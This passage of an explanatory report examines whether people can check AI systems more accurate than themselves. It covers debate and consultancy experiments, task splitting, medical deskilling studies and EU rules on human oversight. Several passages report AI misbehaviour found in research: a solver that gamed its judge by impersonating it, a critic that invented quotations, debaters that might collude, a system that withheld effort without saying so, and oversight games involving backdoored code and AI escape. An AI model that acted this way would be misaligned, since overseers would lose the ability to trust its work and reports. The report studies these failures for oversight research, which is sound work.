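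Consultancy is easy to beat in such experiments because the consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. In ordinary use, an AI gives the answer it rates as most likely, and trusting that answer may be hard to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no public test in which people did better with one of these methods than by consulting a leading model that chose its own answer.

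### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each of 507 people took part in one version of the experiment. They chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

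| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentages imply that it rests on 92 people, who initially did worse than guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance. A separate group went from 52% to 63% after reading debates, which is also encouraging but not conclusive. People's confidence was useful, since the most confident 28% of judgements among those who read debates were right 75% of the time.

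Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker models. Five commercial models were already right between 85% and 93% of the time before any debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A person would therefore have done much better by asking any of these "weak" judges than by reading a debate. Because the model judges started out so accurate, their results are weak evidence about people who know almost nothing about the subject.

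When copies of the same model were assigned opposing beliefs and discussed a debate in groups, those in a correct minority switched to the majority view more often than those in an incorrect minority. In groups of different models, those in an incorrect minority switched more often. This is a reason to use judges with different backgrounds and to count their votes separately. Among people, votes weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time, and discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

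### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

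The overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and 1 time in 11 against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other, then worked out how each model's rating in a game depended on its general ability. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The table gives their estimates for an overseer that is 400 points behind in general ability.

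| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly working against the rest | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is by far the highest, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a random player would almost never win the other games. These figures also account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time.

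A more hopeful result was that better judges won more debates, while better debaters did not become more successful at misleading them. But *Confirmation bias* notes that better judges may have won simply because they knew more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard. All the players were models that the researchers had instructed to deceive, so the percentages are not forecasts for human overseers.

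### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway human judges. They had models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

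The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used such a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

The experiment used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary arguments would probably have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would select for persuasive techniques in a similar way. The experiment also gives little evidence that truth is easier to defend. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages close to guessing. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, which may have been easier.

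In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times, and the model's reward was *r*, the share of votes in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

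Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. The solver had learned to add text that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such text. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Although the judge was a model, these results are direct evidence for the earlier concern that training on approval can favour errors the judge misses.

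The critic learned to exploit the judge too. With no length limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. So once models have learned to bluff, rebuttals may matter more than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

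Better procedures might protect human judges. In the detective experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Nobody has shown that this would help. People may have mentioned physical evidence mostly in cases where it was decisive, which could explain the difference in accuracy.

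### Splitting a question into parts

A model can also break a large question into smaller ones for people or other models to answer, and somebody then combines the answers into a verdict on the whole. For instance, a doctor who can't judge a diagnosis might still be able to judge whether a scan was recent enough and whether a drug could cause the patient's symptoms. This works only if the smaller questions cover everything important, they are easier to judge than the whole, and their answers can be combined soundly.

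Small errors add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 separate points and a person judges each correctly 95% of the time, they will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some problems are also hard to split up. In the earlier stroke example, if one reviewer saw only the irregular pulse and another saw only the drooping face, both might miss how serious the combination was.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry most about combining the parts. They imagine ten studies that each suggest a new AI is safe. If the odds of safety start out even and each study independently doubles them, they rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten studies rest on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Even if each study is sound, someone who wrongly treats them as independent could be far too confident that the AI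 is safe. When AIs do the research, shared training data makes such overlaps more likely and harder to trace.

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested a simple kind of task splitting. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

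The list of suggested questions did not help, as people who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An automatic version, in which models split answers into separate facts and checked each one by searching the web, was no better than asking a model the original question.

Researching the questions also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one that a person confirms may make the conclusion seem more likely. But the questions were hard, and some web pages may have misled even people with no prior belief.

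Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled people towards its level of accuracy, which helped the weakest and may have held back the best. Hiding the answer until a judge has done some research might avoid this, though the medical experiments described earlier found little benefit from having people answer first.

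Bowkis and colleagues respond to the objections about task splitting by arguing that it is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even when some parts remain difficult. To limit the problem of overlapping evidence, they suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few highly informative studies that people can examine closely. They accept that nobody yet knows how well this would work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

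Critics, debaters and models that split up questions are also useful only if they do the work they appear to do. Engels and colleagues note that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A system may withhold effort without saying so, as OpenAI reported in November 2026, and methods built to catch honest mistakes may miss this.

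## Training future checkers when AI does the practice work

Critics, debates and task splitting still need a person who can tell a real flaw from an invented one, and people learn that mostly by doing the work themselves. At the Geneva hospital described near the start, residents draft reports on head scans and senior radiologists finalize them. A resident who works through hundreds of ordinary scans can learn where harmless calcium collects, see what a senior colleague changed, and gradually take on harder cases with less supervision. Learning this way takes many cases. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites research on colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, that put the practice needed for an adequate detection rate at 325 procedures on men and 539 on women. An AI that drafts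 the reports, or clears the ordinary cases so that only hard ones reach a person, takes away some of this practice.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators, including taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the industry was "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Classroom teaching would not replace practice, because people understand and remember little of the theory they never use. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

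### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is losing a skill by relying on automation. Never-skilling is never learning a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a third risk, mis-skilling, in which trainees adopt the AI's errors.

A deskilled specialist may recover with practice, and researchers can measure the loss against that person's earlier results. Trainees who never acquired the skill have no earlier results, so to detect never-skilling, researchers need to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. The second group will be hard to find once AI is everywhere.

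### Experienced endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. After the AI was introduced, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on. The study measured how often the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

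| | Procedures | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The evidence of deskilling is the six-point fall between the first two rows, which cover 1,443 patients and are both for procedures without AI. The 28.4% rate is therefore a rate without AI, and the rate with AI was lower. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it.

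The workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study counted 1,382 procedures in the three months after the AI arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each inspection took and did not know why 37% of the patients were having the procedure. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

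The detection rate with AI is also puzzling, because randomized trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points on average, yet these endoscopists found adenomas no more often with AI than they had before it was introduced. A change in patients could explain this, because it would lower the later rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with the unaided work of endoscopists whom AI had already made worse.

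Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of knowledge.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such fall in a Norwegian trial. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies. Thirteen endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

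| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group's rate was higher in the last phase, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopists had done the procedures, so neither group clearly gained or lost skill. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. If so, specialists who check AI every day could still lose skill.

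The Norwegian results don't rule out deskilling either. For the experienced group, they are compatible with a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. All the trainees in the trial learned with AI, so it cannot show whether AI slowed their progress. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their unaided detection rates held up. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

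Much longer reliance may do more damage. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

These studies all measured how well people work without automation, a skill that matters most if the automation breaks down. But a checker has the AI's answer and needs to notice its errors. The colonoscopy studies did not count the polyps that endoscopists found and the AI missed, so they provide only indirect evidence about checking.

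### Novices who learned with AI

AI helped beginners learn in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, reported in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Medical students attended an hour's lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous. Some had an AI that outlined each growth, described its features and estimated the probability of cancer. Biopsies or three years of follow-up showed that the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

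In the first experiment, 336 students had the AI in the workshop, during the 30 cases, in both or in neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

Only the first and third rows measure unaided skill, and the gain between them is three points. Students who had the AI only in the workshop raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but seemed to miss more cancers.

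The other two rows show how training affected the use of advice. Students who had seen the AI in the workshop rejected its correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers. Training with the AI made students more willing to accept good advice, but not noticeably more willing to accept bad advice. Still, the better group scored 81%, slightly below the 83% that the AI would have scored alone.

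The second experiment, with 240 other students, was a better test of learning because everyone did the last 15 cases alone. Students who had never used the AI were right 78% of the time. Those who had seen its outlines and probabilities in the workshop scored 82%, and those who had used it for the first 15 cases scored 88%.

This is a large gain from 15 cases, but the students took the test immediately afterwards, so it may not last. The comparison group practised alone, so the AI's mostly correct probabilities may have given the other students feedback that this group lacked. A teacher's corrections might have worked as well or better.

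In other experiments, AI made people do worse afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. About half had a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked, then lost it without warning and did three more problems alone.

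| | Right answers alone, after using AI | Right answers alone, without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who didn't understand fractions could avoid exclusion by having the chatbot solve them. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points.

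These experiments provide little evidence about lasting skill. The sessions took about 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on right answers. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance. Some may simply have lost interest once they could no longer use the chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to professional training. They had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

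The way people used the AI seemed to matter. In Anthropic's account of the experiment, four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers (76% against 65%). But people chose how to use the AI, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in learning than in finishing the task.

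The results may differ because the AI replaced different parts of the work. The medical students still had to examine each scan and interpret a probability, while the other participants could get a finished answer without trying the problem. The comparison groups also differed. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after every mistake, so their unaided group had both practice and feedback. AI may help learning when it adds feedback and harm it when it replaces the learner's attempt, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

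### Why an employer may stop training specialists

Even if trainees could learn well with AI, somebody has to pay for their training. Suppose training a specialist costs a hospital $100,000 in supervision and slower work, but the trainee does routine work worth $60,000. In ten years the specialist will be worth $300,000 to an employer, or about $184,000 today at 5% interest. If 40% of trainees stay, the hospital can expect a benefit of about $74,000 for a net cost of $40,000, so training is worth the money.

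If AI does the routine work for almost nothing, the trainee's work no longer offsets the cost of training, and the hospital bears the full $100,000. Training then loses money for the hospital, although the specialist is still worth $184,000 to whoever later employs them. Each hospital would do better to hire specialists trained elsewhere, but if they all did this, there would eventually be nobody to hire. The shortage would take years to appear because existing specialists would keep working, as Bainbridge's experienced operators did.

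The strength of this argument depends on what the specialist will be worth. If AI becomes so accurate that people can correct almost none of its errors, the $300,000 figure may be far too high, and training fewer specialists would be sensible. A hospital deciding today has to guess how good AI will be a decade from now.

In the Norwegian trial, AI raised detection only among inexperienced endoscopists, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it first to trainees and doctors early in their careers. That is good for today's patients, but the temptation to use AI may then be strongest among the doctors who most need practice. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants, expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers, and worries that future programmers may not understand the foundations of their work.

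Some evidence points the other way. Shen and Tamkin's programmers finished only about two minutes sooner with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, so an employer may save little by letting beginners delegate unfamiliar work. Results from He et al. suggest that AI could make training faster, which would lower its cost.

Trainees' caseloads would be a better guide to how much practice they get than hiring figures. A hospital can employ as many trainees as before while each sees fewer routine cases, and a firm may hire fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' readings by 44%, but a hospital could respond by giving trainees a larger share of the remaining readings.

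### Keeping the practice

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The simplest proposal is for people to answer before they see the AI's answer. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, describes guidance that students should use their brain first and check AI second. In the experiments described earlier, this did little for accuracy, but those experiments measured performance on the immediate decision, not learning. The approach is more promising as a way to learn, because trainees still attempt the problem themselves and then get feedback from the AI. None of the experiments followed trainees long enough to show whether it made them better doctors.

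*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. For people who are already competent, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift. This may not be enough on its own. In the Polish study, endoscopists did nearly half of their procedures without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. An AI-free session provides practice but not necessarily feedback, since an endoscopist who misses a polyp may never find out.

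Working without AI can also harm patients. If AI caused the whole increase in detection among the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists, then without it they would find polyps of at least 5 millimetres in about 76 fewer patients per 1,000. With scans, a hospital can avoid most of this harm by having the trainee write a report alone and then running the AI before anyone acts on the report. This is harder to do during a live procedure.

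AI-free sessions could also reveal a loss of skill, but measuring it by detection rate takes many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures from before the fall and another 820 from after it, which would take a single endoscopist a long time. A set of recorded cases with known answers would require fewer, because everyone would see the same cases and the hospital could choose informative ones.

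Simulated cases can also include planted AI errors, which gives trainees practice with errors they would rarely meet in ordinary work. Bainbridge favoured simulators but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also argued that making the real system fail more often, to keep operators alert, would teach them not to trust it. This second objection is weaker if trainees know they are in a simulation, or if the organization reveals each planted error afterwards.

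The experiments with planted errors described earlier tested how people react to bad advice, not whether repeated practice makes them better at spotting it. A hospital could build more realistic exercises from the AI's past mistakes, including those that specialists also missed until a biopsy revealed them.

### Learning from a better system

AI that outperforms experts may also be able to teach them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search inside the program for ideas that human players don't use. The researchers kept only ideas that were missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of these ideas, along with some of the lines of play that AlphaZero had considered. All four did better afterwards.

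This is encouraging because the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though they were much weaker players. But the study included only four grandmasters and compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

Ordinary chatbots may need special instructions to teach well. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse when they had to work without it. A version designed to guide students, rather than just give them answers, partly prevented this.

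Learning from an AI can make people more accurate without making them better at correcting it. Suppose an expert is right 85% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. As calculated earlier, the expert is right and the AI is wrong in 1.9% of cases. If lessons from the AI raise the expert's accuracy to 90%, but also raise the correlation to 0.5 because the expert now thinks more like the AI, that share falls to about 1.2%.

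He and colleagues studied a related risk, that students would all make the same mistakes. Students who practised with the AI shared fewer errors than those who never had it, which made their combined opinions more valuable. But the researchers did not measure whether the students' unaided errors had become more like the AI's, which matters more for their ability to check it. Trainees can reduce this risk by also learning from biopsies, patients' outcomes and human teachers.

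### Doing the task or auditing the system

If AI does most of the work, trainees might spend their time learning to audit it instead. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible shift in doctors' core skills, from memorizing facts to validating an AI's output and adapting it to the patient. Calculators are a precedent for such a change. In the 1960s people feared they would destroy schoolchildren's mathematical skills, but schools kept teaching the basics and moved on to harder reasoning. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the comparison may not hold, because AI is also taking over judgement and interpretation, which people were supposed to move on to.

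Some auditing takes little skill at the underlying task. Checkers can confirm that a cited test is in the patient's file, for example, or count how often they disagree with the AI. Trainees could learn habits like these fairly quickly, along with how an AI's error rate should affect their response to a warning sign.

Other errors, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the blood tests, are visible only to someone who knows the subject. Shen and Tamkin's quiz suggests that people who skip the work have most trouble with this kind of checking, and Bainbridge's argument about unused knowledge suggests that a lecture would not fix the problem. Trainees who will have to judge an AI's reasoning therefore need enough practice at the task to reach their own answer.

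How much practice a checker needs depends on the job. A doctor whose main contribution is to notice a drooping face and add it to the record needs to be good at examining patients, but not necessarily better than the AI at diagnosis. A mathematician who checks the statement of a formal proof has to understand the definitions but may never need to write such a proof by hand. The people who write answer keys and investigate an AI's failures need the deepest knowledge of the task. A hospital may not need many of them, but it cannot tell at the start which trainees will take these roles, so it has to fully train more people than will eventually use the training.

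## What law and professional rules ask of the human checker

The law partly determines what a hospital's human checkers must be able to do. In the European Union, the AI Act sets rules for supervising high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as many medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that machines make on their own. Both laws call for a human checker who is competent and has the power to overrule the system, but neither requires the checker to be more accurate than the system.

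### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 tells companies how to design high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
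- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every answer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The organizations must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous.

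None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Medical devices are in the second group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a separate European Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices.

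The amendment also weakened a more general duty to teach staff about AI. Organizations once had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but now they only have to support its development. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller companies. Article 26's competence requirement for high-risk systems is separate.

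### Can a less accurate reviewer meet these requirements?

A relative novice can meet some of the legal and professional requirements for checking an AI. Radiologists don't have to outperform an AI to learn that it does badly on large masses, as long as somebody has measured this. They can also press a stop button.

Being aware of automation bias may not improve decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial did worse with flawed suggestions despite their 20-hour course on AI. A warning could also do harm, because Article 14 mentions relying on AI too much but not too little. Suppose a warning makes reviewers ten points less likely to accept any advice, good or bad, from an AI that is right 95% of the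 time. Their accuracy on yes-or-no questions would fall by nine points, according to the formula given near the start.

Whether a reviewer is competent depends on the standard used. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that experts with PhDs answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. A physicist with a PhD is competent by the standards of physics, but no expert could correct more than the roughly 6% of answers that the model gets wrong. Article 26 does not define "necessary" competence. If it meant the ability to improve on the system's answers, some organizations might find nobody who qualified.

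A checker's authority is easier to guarantee, and a lack of it can cause harm. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

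But people with the power to override a system may not use it, because they feel unqualified or fear the consequences if the system is right. That fear is often justified when the AI is more accurate than the expert. The expert in the earlier example was wrong in 77% of disagreements with an AI that was right 95% of the time. A rule that lets this expert override the AI doesn't help them judge when to do so.

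The World Economic Forum article proposes that reviewers should have to demonstrate this ability. It also suggests asking whether they could still do the job without the AI, which is a much weaker test. The expert in the example could do the job, but would make the results worse by overriding the AI whenever the two disagreed. A better test would show reviewers a realistic mix of right and wrong AI answers and count how many of their overrides were right.

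Article 14 has one rule that is well suited to reviewers who are less accurate than the AI. If an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A reviewer who doubts the match prevents action but doesn't replace the AI's answer with their own. If each reviewer would accept a false match 20% of the time and their errors were independent, both would accept it 4% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, both would accept it about 10% of the time. Lawmakers can waive the rule for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

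### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains how to apply this in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, which quotes European guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

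The AEPD adds that reviewers need independence and enough time. A person reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day would have to read 21 pages a minute. Putting a person at the end of the process may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organization relies heavily on it.

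These rules are awkward for a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI. Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. But if an AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would change only one answer in 100, and a relative novice might do best to change none. An auditor who looked only at how often reviewers override the AI could not distinguish sensible deference from rubber-stamping. Reviewers who changed answers just to prove their involvement would make the decisions worse.

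The guidelines suggest that a person can check an AI without outperforming it. In one example, a decision is not solely automated because a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account. The Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes similar guidance from 2025, under which reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The doctor who noticed a drooping face that was missing from the patient's record did this without being better than the AI at diagnosis.

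The GDPR may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the EU's member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on changes to data protection law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still have to negotiate with the other EU institutions before any changes become law.

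### Whether human oversight excuses bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. Governments and suppliers can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or taking responsibility for it. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

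More recent work supports part of this criticism. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. When an AI outperforms its reviewers, the illusion is different, because the public believes the reviewers are catching the system's mistakes when the system may be sound and the reviewers may be making its results worse.

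One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in their account of it. Suppose an automated system refuses a claimant a benefit because their file contains someone else's income. The claimant needs an official who will listen to their objection, correct the file and explain the new decision, however accurate the system usually is.

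This is a good reason to keep human review, but not to claim that it makes a superior system more accurate. An official who approves every refusal in seconds doesn't provide a fair hearing. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies, but the evidence should match the purpose of the review. For appeals, an agency could measure how many people with a valid objection get the decision corrected.

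### Four jobs for one person

Laws and professional rules often give one person four different jobs.

| Job | What it requires | Does the person have to be more accurate than the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors in individual answers | Knowledge that the AI lacks or has not used | Yes, on the cases where they override it |
| Deciding what matters to the person affected | Understanding that person's goals and circumstances | No |
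| Answering for the result | A duty to explain the decision and real control over it | No |
| Stopping a failing system | Records of its performance and the authority to halt it | No |

Parsons and Rodman's defence of doctors is mainly about the second and third jobs. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, but argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. According to UVA Research News, they also think that clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will answer for the result. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider how each choice might affect their relationship if it goes badly.

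Having a stake in the result can make a doctor more careful, but it doesn't give the doctor knowledge they lack. It can also lead a doctor who fears blame to order unnecessary tests.

The American Medical Association takes a similar view in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It expects physicians to help decide which of their current tasks technology can safely support, and it does not aim to preserve them all. But it wants physicians to keep enough independent expertise to exercise judgement, provide oversight and remain accountable. A relative novice may have that much expertise and still catch few of the AI's errors.

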